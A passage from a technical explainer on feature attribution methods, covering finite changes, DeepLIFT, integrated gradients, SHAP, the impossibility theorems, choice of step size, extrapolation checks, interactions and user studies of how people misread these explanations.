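Some finite changes also fail to reveal saturation. From x = 2, the prediction stays at 1 after any increase, and after any decrease of up to one unit. A decrease of two units lowers it by 1.

When a model has several features, changing each one separately may not reveal its influence, even if the steps are large. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a network equivalent to f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the prediction is 1 and both slopes are zero. Setting either feature to 0 leaves the prediction at 1, so an analyst who tested them one at a time this way would conclude that neither mattered. Setting both to 0 lowers the prediction to 0.

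Kinks can also exaggerate a feature's contribution. A common method, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. For the function max(0, x − 10), it gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the prediction rises only from 0 to 0.01. Shrikumar and colleagues saw a similar effect in a network trained on simulated DNA. As the sequence matched a known pattern more closely, the pattern's score jumped at one level of match and changed little beyond it.

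How often saturation causes trouble depends on the model. In a network that classified handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient × input performed about as well as integrated gradients, a method designed to handle saturation. They suggest that saturation is uncommon on that task. However, this is one small network, and a zero slope does not show whether a larger change to the input would change the prediction.

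### Comparing with a reference input

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method replaces slopes with differences from a reference input. The analyst chooses a neutral or default reference, such as an all-black image for white digits on a black background. DeepLIFT then assigns each feature a contribution, and the contributions add up to the difference between the actual and reference outputs.

DeepLIFT does this in one backward pass by giving each connection in the network a multiplier, the contribution divided by the change in the input. In a linear operation, the multiplier is the weight. For a function of a single input such as ReLU, the basic rule uses the secant slope between the reference value and the actual value. DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each route from a feature to the output, then adds the products.

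In the two-feature example, let the reference be x₁ = x₂ = 0.

1. The quantity inside the ReLU, 1 − x₁ − x₂, goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2. Each feature contributes −1.
2. The ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. Its multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5, so each feature contributes −0.5.
3. The final operation subtracts the ReLU's output from 1, which reverses the sign. Each feature contributes +0.5 to the total change of 1.

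DeepLIFT therefore gives credit to both features where the slopes are zero. But the credit can depend on how the network performs the calculation. These two formulas have the same output for every input:

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)).

Both formulas give 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and 0 at the reference (0, 0). DeepLIFT's basic rule assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for the first formula, and 2 and −1 for the second.

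*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats this as a basic defect and traces it to the fact that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for finite differences. Multiplying secant slopes is exact in a single chain of one-input functions, because the intermediate differences cancel. But when the network combines several features, as it does with x₁ and x₂ here, the prediction function alone no longer determines the attribution.

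### Averaging slopes along a path

Integrated gradients avoids this dependence by using only slopes of the whole prediction function, along the straight line from a baseline x′ (the counterpart of DeepLIFT's reference) to the input x. The attribution for feature i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ fᵢ′(x′ + t × (x − x′)) dt,

where fᵢ′ is the slope with respect to feature i and t is the fraction of the path completed.

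For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the finite change f(2) − f(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Software approximates the integral by averaging slopes at a limited number of points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%, although its translation model needed 100 to 1,000. It recommends checking that the attributions add up to the finite change and adding points if they do not. This check is worthwhile even for the one-feature example, where the paper's formula, with a slope of zero at the kink, gives 0.9 with 20 points and 0.993 with 300.

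The exact result also requires a prediction function without jumps. Along a path from 4.9 to 5.9, the tree model that jumps at 5 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so integrated gradients assigns the feature 0 even though the prediction rises by 10. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) fixes this by splitting the prediction function into a continuous part and a piecewise constant part. It integrates the slopes of the continuous part and credits the jumps separately. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains that if several features could be responsible for a jump, the method compares predictions with different subsets of those features moved across the jump.

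To divide a finite change among features with integrated gradients, an analyst can use the patient's current values as the baseline, instead of a neutral input, and the values after the step as the input. When both of the patient's equally weighted features rise by one unit, the method assigns each half of the 35.1-point increase, about 17.5 points. This is more than the 13.2 points from raising either one alone, because each share includes part of the extra effect of raising both.

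Other methods also divide the change in prediction exactly among the features. Consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so that the prediction rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire path. The Shapley method moves the features one at a time, averages their contributions over every possible order, and gives each feature one half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* concedes that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more generally that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and that a study should report its reference and path along with the attributions.

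A path average also leaves out the shape of the curve, because averaging the slopes along the path discards the differences between them. The functions x / 2 and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) both rise from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, so both receive an attribution of 1. But the first rises steadily, while the second reaches 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat.

### The impossibility theorems

This loss of shape is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a small change to the input would do. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of attribution methods can be no better than random guessing for this purpose. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

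- Completeness: the attributions add up to the finite change from the baseline, or from the average prediction if there are several baselines.
- Linearity: the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a popular method that applies the Shapley average to features switched from their baseline to their actual values.

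For the theorems to apply, the class of possible models must also include some that behave differently from each other near the case but compensate elsewhere, so that their attributions are the same. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the region that the question is about.

Three one-feature models show why the result holds. The baseline is x = 0 and the case is x = 2.

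| Model | Attribution | Slope at x = 2 | Change from x = 2 to x = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x / 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

All three models predict 0 at the baseline and 1 for the case, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for each. Suppose that an analyst has only this attribution and must decide whether raising x to 2.5 would increase the prediction. Any decision rule answers "yes" with some probability q when the attribution is 1, so it is right with probability q for the first model and 1 − q for the third. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the analyst ignored the attribution and answered "yes" at random with probability q.

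Bilodeau and colleagues' general result is that sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1 for any rule based on a complete and linear attribution. Sensitivity here is the lowest probability of a correct "yes" among all models for which "yes" is right, and specificity is the equivalent for "no". The same limit holds with more features. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, integrated gradients and SHAP give each feature its own finite change from the baseline, so the one-feature argument applies again.

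If the analyst knew that the model was a straight line, an attribution of 1 over two units would establish a slope of 0.5. Even without knowing this, the analyst could conclude from the attribution that returning x to the baseline would change the output by exactly −1.

The theorem does not apply to slopes because they are not complete. In the table, their signs correctly predict the direction of the change to 2.5. For a smooth model, a non-zero slope always has the right sign if the step is small enough.

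The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that completeness and linearity do not guarantee attributions better than guessing, but not that attributions are no better than guessing for the networks people actually train. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misdescribes it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Integrated gradients and SHAP do satisfy completeness and linearity, but these properties are not enough to answer the analyst's question.

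### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine what else an analyst must know about a model before an explanation becomes useful. They start with a class of models that the trained model could belong to, draw a random sample of inputs, and consider which combinations of predictions on that sample are possible. An explanation is informative if it can rule out a combination that is still possible given the prediction for the original case.

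By this definition, slopes are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and even for functions whose slopes stay within a fixed bound. They become informative if the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes, is also bounded. For example, the function x + 0.001 × sin(5000x) never differs from the line x by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −4 and 6. At x = 0 the slope is 6, while increasing x by a full unit raises the prediction by only about 1. The slope is correct, but it describes a ripple too small to matter. A bound on curvature excludes such ripples, and the bound on the tangent's error also requires it.

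Günther and colleagues find that a slope of zero in a tree shows only that the tree has no split exactly at the case. SHAP values are informative for trees with a known maximum depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth. The standard for being informative is fairly low, since an explanation meets it even if it restricts predictions only in a tiny neighbourhood.

A single finite change is no better by this standard. It gives the prediction at one more input, and a random sample from a continuous range will almost never include that point. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for explanations that provide one input the model classifies differently. Without limits on how fast the model's output can change, we can't infer anything from such an input about its neighbours. The finite change still gives the exact change in the prediction over its own step.

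A zero attribution can be as misleading as a zero slope. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a model of two features whose data lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, even though the prediction depends on that feature. SHAP also uses predictions at points outside the ring, and these can cancel the feature's effect. They prove that an analyst can safely discard a feature if its SHAP values are zero for all combinations of the features' individual values. In practice, they recommend shuffling each data column independently before calculating and averaging the SHAP values.

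*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable and complete. This is because different, equally good models rank the features differently. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a separate result that applies even when the model is fixed.

### Querying the model directly

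Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. For the three models in the table, one more prediction at x = 2.5 answers the question that the attribution could not.

Questions about a range of steps need more predictions. To estimate what share of all steps within a stated range would raise the prediction, an analyst can draw steps at random, make a prediction for each and count the increases. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random steps are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on how many features the model has, and the method works for trees, saturated networks and any other model the analyst can query.

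Direct queries can also check attributions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several attribution methods with direct interventions on features inside a language model, and found that agreement between the methods did not predict their agreement with the measured effects.

However, random queries can miss rare behaviour. If only one step in a million lowers the prediction sharply, 18,400 queries will probably not include such a step. The result also depends on the range the analyst draws steps from. If that range includes unrealistic inputs, the result will be precise but won't describe the model's behaviour on realistic inputs alone.

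## Choosing the step

Calculating a finite change requires choosing a step size. Löwe and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method because the step size fundamentally influences the result. They recommend some reasoning about the step beforehand instead of relying on exploration alone.

### A unit that fits the question

The best way to choose a step is to consider the decision that the result will inform. If a drug lowers blood pressure by about 10 mmHg, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs the change in the model's prediction for a step of −10 mmHg. For body weight, Löwe and colleagues suggest one kilogram as a more natural increment than one gram. But Scholbeck and colleagues point out that a one-kilogram change may have little effect on the body, whereas a doctor could reasonably advise a patient to lose five kilograms.

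The analyst must convert the step to the units of the training data. If the model was trained on weights in grams, a step of five kilograms is 5,000. Entering 5 gives the effect of five grams, and there will be no error message because the result will be a believable number near zero.

When the context doesn't suggest a step, one recorded unit is a common default. The summary function in the *fmeffects* package uses a step of 1, or 0.01 for features with a small range. In the bicycle data, which store humidity as a fraction, these steps are one degree of temperature and one percentage point of humidity. On average, the temperature step adds 58 predicted rentals a day and the humidity step removes 20. A degree and a percentage point are not comparable amounts, so these effects don't show that temperature is three times as important as humidity.

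### Steps based on the spread of the data

Some features, such as a questionnaire score, have no natural unit. Analysts then often use a step of one standard deviation. *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects* (Mize, 2019) lists this as a usual choice, along with one unit. Another option is a share of the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A few extreme values can inflate the standard deviation but hardly affect the interquartile range. Scholbeck and colleagues use steps of 20% of this range in part of their analysis of wine ratings.

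Steps measured in standard deviations make features easier to compare, but they depend on the dataset as well as the model. Two hospitals that apply the same model to the same patient will get different figures if one of them has more varied patients. A report should therefore give the standard deviation in the feature's own units.

In software, a step of "one standard deviation" may also work differently than the analyst expects. According to *Comparisons Between Predictions Made With Different Regressor Values*, the manual page for the `comparisons` function in marginaleffects, the option "sd" compares two values on either side of the feature's mean instead of starting from each case's observed value. Suppose the patient's feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, with x again measured from the patient's present value. The option then compares x = 2 with x = 4, a change of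 40.8 points, while moving one standard deviation up from the patient's own value adds 35.1 points. To get the second figure, the analyst has to enter the step as a number.

### Increases and decreases

For the patient at 10% risk, two units up add 35.1 points and two units down remove only 8.5. Adding the two changes shows where the difference comes from:

[f(x + h) − f(x)] + [f(x − h) − f(x)] = f(x + h) + f(x − h) − 2f(x) ≈ f″(x) × h².

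This sum is zero on a straight line, where an increase and an equal decrease in the input change the output by opposite amounts. On a curve, it grows roughly with the square of the step. For the patient, it is 7.1 points for a step of one unit and 26.6 points for a step of two.

A decrease that reverses an increase changes the prediction by the same amount. If the patient's feature rises by two units and then falls by two, the risk returns to 10%, so the fall removes the 35.1 points that the rise added. The same holds for a feature with two values. marginaleffects' *Counterfactual comparisons*, a chapter of Arel-Bundock's book, uses the model of whether people sought to learn their HIV status. For an adult aged 18 to 35 at distance 2 from the test centre, an offer of money raises the predicted probability by 46.5 percentage points. Withdrawing the offer lowers it by the same amount, because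 both changes are between the same two predictions.

Even the default direction can differ between versions of a program. According to release notes hosted by the R Project, `comparisons` switched from centred to forward steps for numeric features, with small differences in non-linear models. The patient's result changes considerably, from 9.2 points with a one-unit step centred on the present value (half a unit below to half a unit above) to 13.2 points with a forward step.

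### Changing a category

The step for a categorical feature is a change of category. In the bicycle data, switching all 710 days without rain to "rain" lowers predicted rentals by 803 a day on average. Löwe and colleagues leave out the 21 rainy days, for which the change would be zero. Switching the 268 misty or rainy days to "clear" raises predicted rentals by 386 a day on average. Only 21 of those days were rainy, so this is not the reverse of switching to rain.

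Econometricians more often compare every category with a fixed reference category. In the HIV example, marginaleffects uses people under 18 as the reference. The predicted probability is 0.4 points higher for ages 18 to 35 and 3.6 points higher for people over 35. Another option is to compare each category with the one before it, which gives 3.2 points for the step from the middle group to the oldest. All of these figures are correct, but readers can't tell which one a table contains if it is labeled only "effect of age over 35".

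With a reference category, both endpoints may be artificial. For a 25-year-old, comparing the oldest and youngest groups uses two ages that this person does not have. The version used by Löwe and colleagues starts from the observed category, so one endpoint is always real.

### Reporting the step, and more than one

On a curved function, the change in output is not proportional to the size of the step, so a report must state the step used. The introduction to *fmeffects* on R-universe warns that the choice of step can strongly affect both individual and average effects in models such as random forests. The table shows two simple cases.

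| Step | Change for the patient, starting at 10% risk | Change in f(x) = x², starting at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +13.2 points | −1 |
| 2 | +35.1 points | 0 |
| 3 | +59.1 points | +3 |
| 4 | +75.8 points | +8 |

For the patient, doubling the step from one unit to two multiplies the change by 2.7, and doubling it again multiplies the change by 2.2. For x², the sign of the change also depends on the step. An analyst who used only the two-unit step would find no effect, and one who chose the step after seeing the results could report a decrease, no effect or an increase.

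The bicycle forest behaves similarly. Raising humidity by one percentage point lowers predicted rentals by 20 on average, but lowering it by 10 points raises them by 108, about half the 200 that scaling up the one-point effect would give.

An analyst can report results for several steps, which takes only one more prediction per case for each added step. This helps most when readers have different steps in mind, and it guards against choosing a step because its result is striking. The analyst can also search for the longest step over which the prediction changes almost linearly.

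### Extrapolation

A large step can take a case to feature values where the model had little or no training data, so predictions there are extrapolations. Slopes rarely have this problem because a tiny step stays close to the original case, although that case may already be unusual.

Scholbeck and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a random forest. They draw x uniformly between −5 and 5 and set y to x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then train the forest and calculate the finite change in its prediction for a step of 1 from every point. For x², this change is 2x + 1, which rises steadily from −9 at x = −5 to 9 at x = 4. From any x above 4, the step ends beyond 5, where there were no training data. The forest's changes there are irregular and do not follow the earlier pattern.

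The forest's trees have no splits beyond the largest training value, so every input above it gets the same prediction, an average of training targets near x = 5, which is roughly 25. A step from 4.5 to 5.5 therefore adds about 5 to the forest's prediction, although x² increases by 10. A step from 5 to 6 adds almost nothing, although x² increases by 11. Anyone who read the forest's effects as facts about the data would conclude that the influence of x fades where it is strongest. Other models fail differently. A ReLU network, for example, eventually continues in a straight line.

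Löwe and colleagues accept such finite changes as valid descriptions of the model but expect them to be poor descriptions of the process behind the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is stricter and does not count the model's behaviour at such inputs as interpretation at all. The milder position seems right, because whether the model's predictions at these inputs are useful depends on the purpose. A rental firm needs these predictions if it wants to know what its software will predict in an unprecedented heatwave, but should ignore them if it wants to know how heat affects cyclists.

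### Detecting extrapolation

Software can check the start and the end of each step in several ways.

- **Range check.** Every feature must lie between its smallest and largest training values. The *fmeffects* package offers this check. It is simple but misses empty corners. If two features run from 0 to 10 and never differ by more than 1, the input (9, 1) passes although no training case is near it.
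- **Convex hull.** The input must lie inside the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training data. This catches (9, 1), but if the data form a ring, the empty middle still passes.
- **Local density.** An outlier score measures how isolated the input is from its nearest training cases. It can find gaps inside the hull, but the analyst has to decide how isolated is too isolated.
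- **Comparison with uniform data.** The analyst adds artificial points spread evenly over the feature ranges and trains a classifier to tell them from real cases. If the classifier considers an input more likely to be artificial than real, the input counts as an extrapolation.

The last method estimates U / (U + P), where U is the density of the uniform points at the input and P is the density of the real data. A value above 0.5 indicates extrapolation. But with many features, even a large artificial sample leaves most of the space empty, and the classifier performs poorly.

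In the range check on the bicycle data, raising the temperature by 5 degrees puts 48 of the 731 days out of range, while lowering humidity by 10 points puts only one out of range. When Löwe and colleagues make both changes and also reduce the wind speed by 5 miles per hour, the number rises to 117.

### Shortening the step or dropping the case

Scholbeck and colleagues suggest leaving a case out if its starting point is an extrapolation. If only the endpoint is an extrapolation, the analyst can shorten the step until it ends among the training data, or drop the case.

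For a single patient, shortening the step is usually better than dropping the case, which leaves no answer. The report must then state the shorter step. But if an analyst shortens the step for only some cases in a dataset, the average combines changes measured over different step sizes. One remedy is to use the shorter step for every case.

Dropping cases keeps the question the same but changes the population. The 48 days that fail the temperature check are the days within 5 degrees of the highest recorded temperature, so the average increase of 307 rentals leaves out the hottest days. That average covers 683 days, while the average for a one-degree step covers all 731, so the two differ in their days as well as their steps. The analyst should report how many cases were dropped and where in the temperature range they fell.

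### Features that move together

A short step in one feature can also produce an unrealistic case if that feature is tied to others. Switching a July day to "winter" in the bicycle data leaves its July temperature unchanged. Such a day passes the range check, because July temperatures and winter days both occur in the data. Likewise, switching a dry day to "rain" keeps the humidity of a dry day.

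Sometimes one input exactly determines another. Mize considers regressions that contain both income and its square. Income cannot rise while its square stays the same, so the analyst must change both. Suppose the prediction includes 2x − 0.1x², where x is income, and x rises from 5 to 6. The prediction changes by 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. Holding the square fixed would incorrectly give a change of 2.

When the tie between features is only statistical, the analyst can step one feature alone or move the others with it. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, describes a similar choice when replacing a feature's value. Replacing one correlated feature alone can force the model to extrapolate, while drawing realistic values for it given the other features answers a different question. For example, suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂, and x₁ is typically 0.8 higher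 when x₂ is 1 higher. Raising x₂ alone by 1 does not change the prediction, but if x₁ moves with it as it does in the data, the prediction rises by 0.8. The first result correctly shows that the model does not use x₂, and the second shows what the model would predict for a typical case with a higher x₂.

Realistic changes also require some description of how the features vary together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends keeping changes close to the data, for example with a generative model, but notes that the generative model must then be validated too. Accumulated local effects also address correlated features, by combining many short local steps.

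The same problem affects permutation importance, a method that shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Shuffling breaks the feature's relationship with the other features. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) develops a statistical test that detects when extrapolation has made these importance scores unreliable. A finite change with a short step is less exposed to this problem than shuffling, which can move a feature across its whole range.

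### Joint steps and interactions

A joint step moves several features at once. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ gives a prediction of 1 at the point (1, 1).

| Change | New prediction | Finite change |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ by 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Raise x₂ by 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 |
| Raise both by 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 |

The two separate changes add up to 2, but the joint change is 3. The remaining 1 is the interaction, which arises because x₁ has a larger effect when x₂ is higher. It combines four predictions:

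f(x₁ + h₁, x₂ + h₂) − f(x₁ + h₁, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂ + h₂) + f(x₁, x₂).

The result here is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. If a model is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, the result is zero for every step.

Both slopes at (1, 1) are 1, so using them gives a predicted increase of 2 for the joint step, which omits the interaction. The interaction for this function is h₁ × h₂. If both steps are 0.1, the true change is 0.21 and the slopes give 0.20. The interaction shrinks faster than the steps do, which is why adding the slopes' contributions is correct only to first order.

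When both of the patient's equally weighted features rise by one unit, the predicted risk rises by 35.1 percentage points, but the slopes account for only 18.0 of them. The interaction between the features accounts for 8.7 of the remaining 17.1 points, and the curvature in each feature separately accounts for the other 8.4. The model has no product term, so the interaction is zero on the log-odds scale. It appears on the probability scale because the S-shaped curve gets steeper as this patient's risk rises.

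Mize therefore advises sociologists who care about probabilities to test interactions with second differences, which are differences between finite changes. Mize found that 50 of 53 articles on non-linear interactions in the *American Sociological Review* between 2004 and 2016 relied only on the coefficient of the product term.

To measure an interaction, the separate changes must start from the same case. In the HIV example, offering money adds 46.5 points at distance 2, and moving one unit further away removes 2.9 points for someone who has the offer. These changes add up to almost exactly the 43.7 points added by making both, but only because the second starts where the first ends, so their sum can't be used to measure the interaction. The model's coefficients imply that the extra distance removes 3.8 points for someone without an offer. When both changes start from distance 2 with no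 offer, they add up to 42.7 points. The combined change is 43.7, so the interaction is 1.0 point.

An average interaction near zero can also mislead, because large individual interactions may cancel out. In the bicycle data, 5 more degrees add 307 rentals, 10 points less humidity add 108, and both together add 414. Löwe and colleagues conclude that there is no additional interaction on average, but individual days may still have large ones. Oh gives an example from a model of medical insurance charges, where the interaction part of smoking's effect changes sign at a body-mass index of 30.

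The size of an interaction does not show how the features work together either. Oh compares two rules for features x₁ and x₂, each of which is high half the time. The first rule predicts 1 if either feature is high, and the second only if both are. Removing a feature means averaging over its possible values. When both features are high, the first rule gives an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. When only x₁ is high, the second rule gives the same value, 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. In the first case each feature makes the other unnecessary, while in the second the low value of x₂ prevents x₁ from having any effect. Reporting all four predictions preserves this difference.

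The number of predictions needed to separate every interaction doubles with each added feature, reaching 1,024 for ten features, but measuring the total effect of a joint step takes only two.

### The reverse question

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest step that changes the model's prediction to a chosen one. Löwe and colleagues describe this as the reverse of a finite change, for which we choose the step first and then compute the new prediction. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know the smallest change that would lead the model to accept the application.

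Suppose the patient wants a risk of 5%. The log-odds must fall from −2.197 to −2.944, so the smallest step is −0.75 units. A step calculated from the slope of 9 points per unit would be −0.56, which lowers the risk only to 6.0%. Most models have no such formula, so software has to search by trying many steps.

With several features, the smallest step that produces a given change in output depends on how the analyst measures size. Suppose a model computes x₁ × x₂ and both features start at 1. We can raise the output to 4 by raising x₁ alone by 3 or by raising both features by 1. Raising both is the smallest step by straight-line distance, with a length of √2, or about 1.4, but raising x₁ alone changes fewer features. If the features have different units, such as kilograms and years, the analyst also has to weight them before measuring distance.

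There may also be no solution. For example, no change in x can bring the prediction 1 − max(0, 1 − x) above 1. In other models, several different steps may work equally well. For the decision tree that jumps from 0 to 10 at x = 5, the smallest step from 4.9 that changes the prediction is 0.1. This step ends exactly at the split, so a small error in measuring x could undo the change.

The search can also end at an input unlike any in the training data, because it only looks for a small step that reaches the target. The search therefore has to include the extrapolation checks. For a loan applicant, it must also exclude steps that nobody can take, such as becoming five years younger.

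## What a finite change leaves out between its endpoints

Two more units raise the patient's predicted risk from 10% to 45.1%. The finite change of 35.1 percentage points is exact, but it uses only two predictions, and any number of curves could connect them. The table compares the patient's model with four invented models that have the same endpoints.

| Model | Start | 0.5 units | 1 unit | 1.5 units | 2 units |
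|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's model | 10.0% | 15.5% | 23.2% | 33.2% | 45.1% |
| Straight line | 10.0% | 18.8% | 27.5% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Threshold at 1.8 units | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 45.1% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 10.0% | 45.1% | 45.1% | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| Rise, then a fall | 10.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 57.5% | 45.1% |

The differences matter to anyone who can influence how far the feature moves. Suppose a doctor expects the feature to rise by two units over the next few years, and that a treatment would limit the rise to one unit. Suppose also that the model's predictions stay correct for treated patients, which is a causal assumption.

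If the model is a straight line, the treatment avoids half of the extra risk, or 17.5 points. If the model has the threshold, the treatment avoids all 35.1 points, and so would a weaker treatment that held the rise to 1.7 units. If it has the plateau, the treatment avoids none of the extra risk, because the risk has already reached 45.1% after half a unit. If the risk rises and then falls, the treatment leaves the patient with a 70% risk, which is 24.9 points higher than with no treatment. In the patient's actual model, the treatment avoids 21.9 points, because the second unit adds more risk than the first.

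These shapes are common. Every decision tree that uses the feature has thresholds, and a saturated network has plateaus. Löwe and colleagues warn that readers may mistake a finite change for a linear effect, and that when the model's output curves over the step, the change does not fully describe the model's local behaviour. The mistake takes several forms, each of which is a correct reading under some condition.

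### Scaling the step down

One unit adds 13.2 points in the model. Assuming that half the step gives half the change would put the increase at 17.5 points, which is too high by 4.3 points, or about a third of the true change.

The linear reading is correct for half the step if the prediction at the midpoint lies on the secant. It is correct for every fraction of the step only if the prediction stays on the secant throughout, which a check at the midpoint can't establish. Suppose the same model is applied to a second patient, whose feature rises by six units. The log-odds go from −3 to 3, and the risk goes from 4.7% to 95.3%. At the midpoint the log-odds are 0 and the risk is 50%, so half the step gives exactly half the change. But a quarter of the step adds only 13.5 percentage points, not the 22.6 that a linear reading gives.

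### Scaling up and reversing the sign

If the effect were linear, doubling the step to four units would add 70.2 points to the predicted risk, but the model adds 75.8. Tripling it to six units would add 105.3 points, which would put the risk at 115%, but the model adds 87.8. The linear estimate happens to match the model at about 4.7 units.

Scaling up a finite change to predict the effect of a larger one is justified if the model continues along the same straight line beyond the endpoint. A straight line within the step is not enough. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises in a straight line by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, but doesn't change as x goes from 1 to 2.

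Reversing the sign of a finite change to estimate the effect of the opposite step also applies it outside the interval it measured. If the effect were linear, a decrease of two units would leave the patient with a risk of −25.1%, but the model's prediction falls by only 8.5 points. For a given step size, reversing the sign is correct when the starting prediction is exactly halfway between the predictions one step up and one step down.

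### Dividing by the step

The patient's secant slope of 17.5 points per unit is a correct average over the two units, but it is wrong as the effect of either one, since the first adds 13.2 points and the second adds 21.9. Similarly, someone who pays 20% of their income in tax may pay much more than 20% of the next pound they earn.

A car's fuel use, for example, falls most steeply at the low end of the miles-per-gallon scale. Harvard Business Review's *Linear thinking in a nonlinear world* (2017) points out that going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves more fuel than going from 20 to 50. Over 100 miles, a car uses 10 gallons at 10 miles per gallon, 5 at 20 and 2 at 50. Going from 10 to 50 saves 8 gallons, an average of 0.2 gallons for each extra mile per gallon. A driver who applied that average to the improvement from 10 to 20 would expect to save 2 gallons but would save 5.

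The "effect per unit" also depends on the size of the step. For the patient, it is 19.7 points with a step of three units and 14.6 with a step of six. A table that divides every finite change by its step therefore hides the choice of step without removing its influence. The division is harmless if the model is linear over the step. Otherwise, the report should state the step, as in "an average of 17.5 points per unit over the next two units".

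### Reading zero change as no effect

For f(x) = x², the prediction is 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1, so the finite change between them is zero. Along the step, the prediction falls to 0 at x = 0 and then rises back to 1. The secant has slope 0, while the derivative increases from −2 to 2.

If very low and very high body weights both raise health risk, a model could easily predict the same risk at two such extremes. The finite difference between them would then be zero, and someone who read that as "weight does not matter" would miss that the predicted risk is lowest at a weight in between.

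By the mean value theorem, a zero change over a smooth curve guarantees zero slope at at least one point inside the step. It guarantees zero slope throughout the step only if the prediction never reverses direction, because a curve that only rises or only falls cannot return to its starting height after leaving it. An analyst who knows that the model is monotonic in the feature can therefore conclude from a zero change that the feature has no effect within that step, though it may have one outside it.

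### Evidence on how readers interpret a change

The psychological evidence on whether these misreadings are common is indirect. It comes from user studies of explanations and from experiments on how people learn relationships between two quantities.

The closest user study is *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 180 people through a crowdworking site and divided them between two tasks. One task used a logistic regression that predicted income, and the other used one that predicted whether employees would leave. In each task, a third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw tables of alternative cases in which some features had changed, with the model's confidence in each, and a third saw graphs of confidence against one feature. Participants then answered ten questions, each of which described three people, by choosing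 the person for whom they thought the model would be most confident.

Both kinds of explanation improved the scores. Le and colleagues also asked participants to give reasons for their answers and sorted the reasons into types. In the employee task, they attributed 39 of 41 errors about categorical features in the table group, and 21 of 27 in the graph group, to a false assumption of a linear relationship. For example, one participant thought that a higher job level always meant higher confidence, while another, who had the graph, saw that confidence peaked at level 2. The income task produced no such errors. Le and colleagues attribute this difference to the labels, because most of the categories in the employee task appeared as numbers, while those in the income task appeared as words.

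The 95% and 78% are shares of the wrong answers, and most answers were right. Among all classified reasons about categorical features in the employee task, the linear assumption accounts for about 17% in the table group and 10% in the graph group. Participants also only had to rank cases, and someone who expects confidence to keep rising with job level may not expect it to rise in equal steps.

Some participants in the same study were cautious about scaling up. When those in the graph group declined to answer a question about a continuous feature, it was often because the value lay outside the graph's range (9 of 14 reasons in the income task and 6 of 13 in the employee task). Their caution was reasonable, because the graph showed no predictions beyond its range. Le and colleagues treat these refusals as a shortcoming of the explanation and recommend showing every relevant value.

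*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. The 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, judged statements about four types of explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. One type was a counterfactual explanation of a disease-risk model: the person would have received a low-risk prediction with a glucose level of 150 and a body-mass index of 29. Participants also learned that this was the smallest change that would reverse the prediction.

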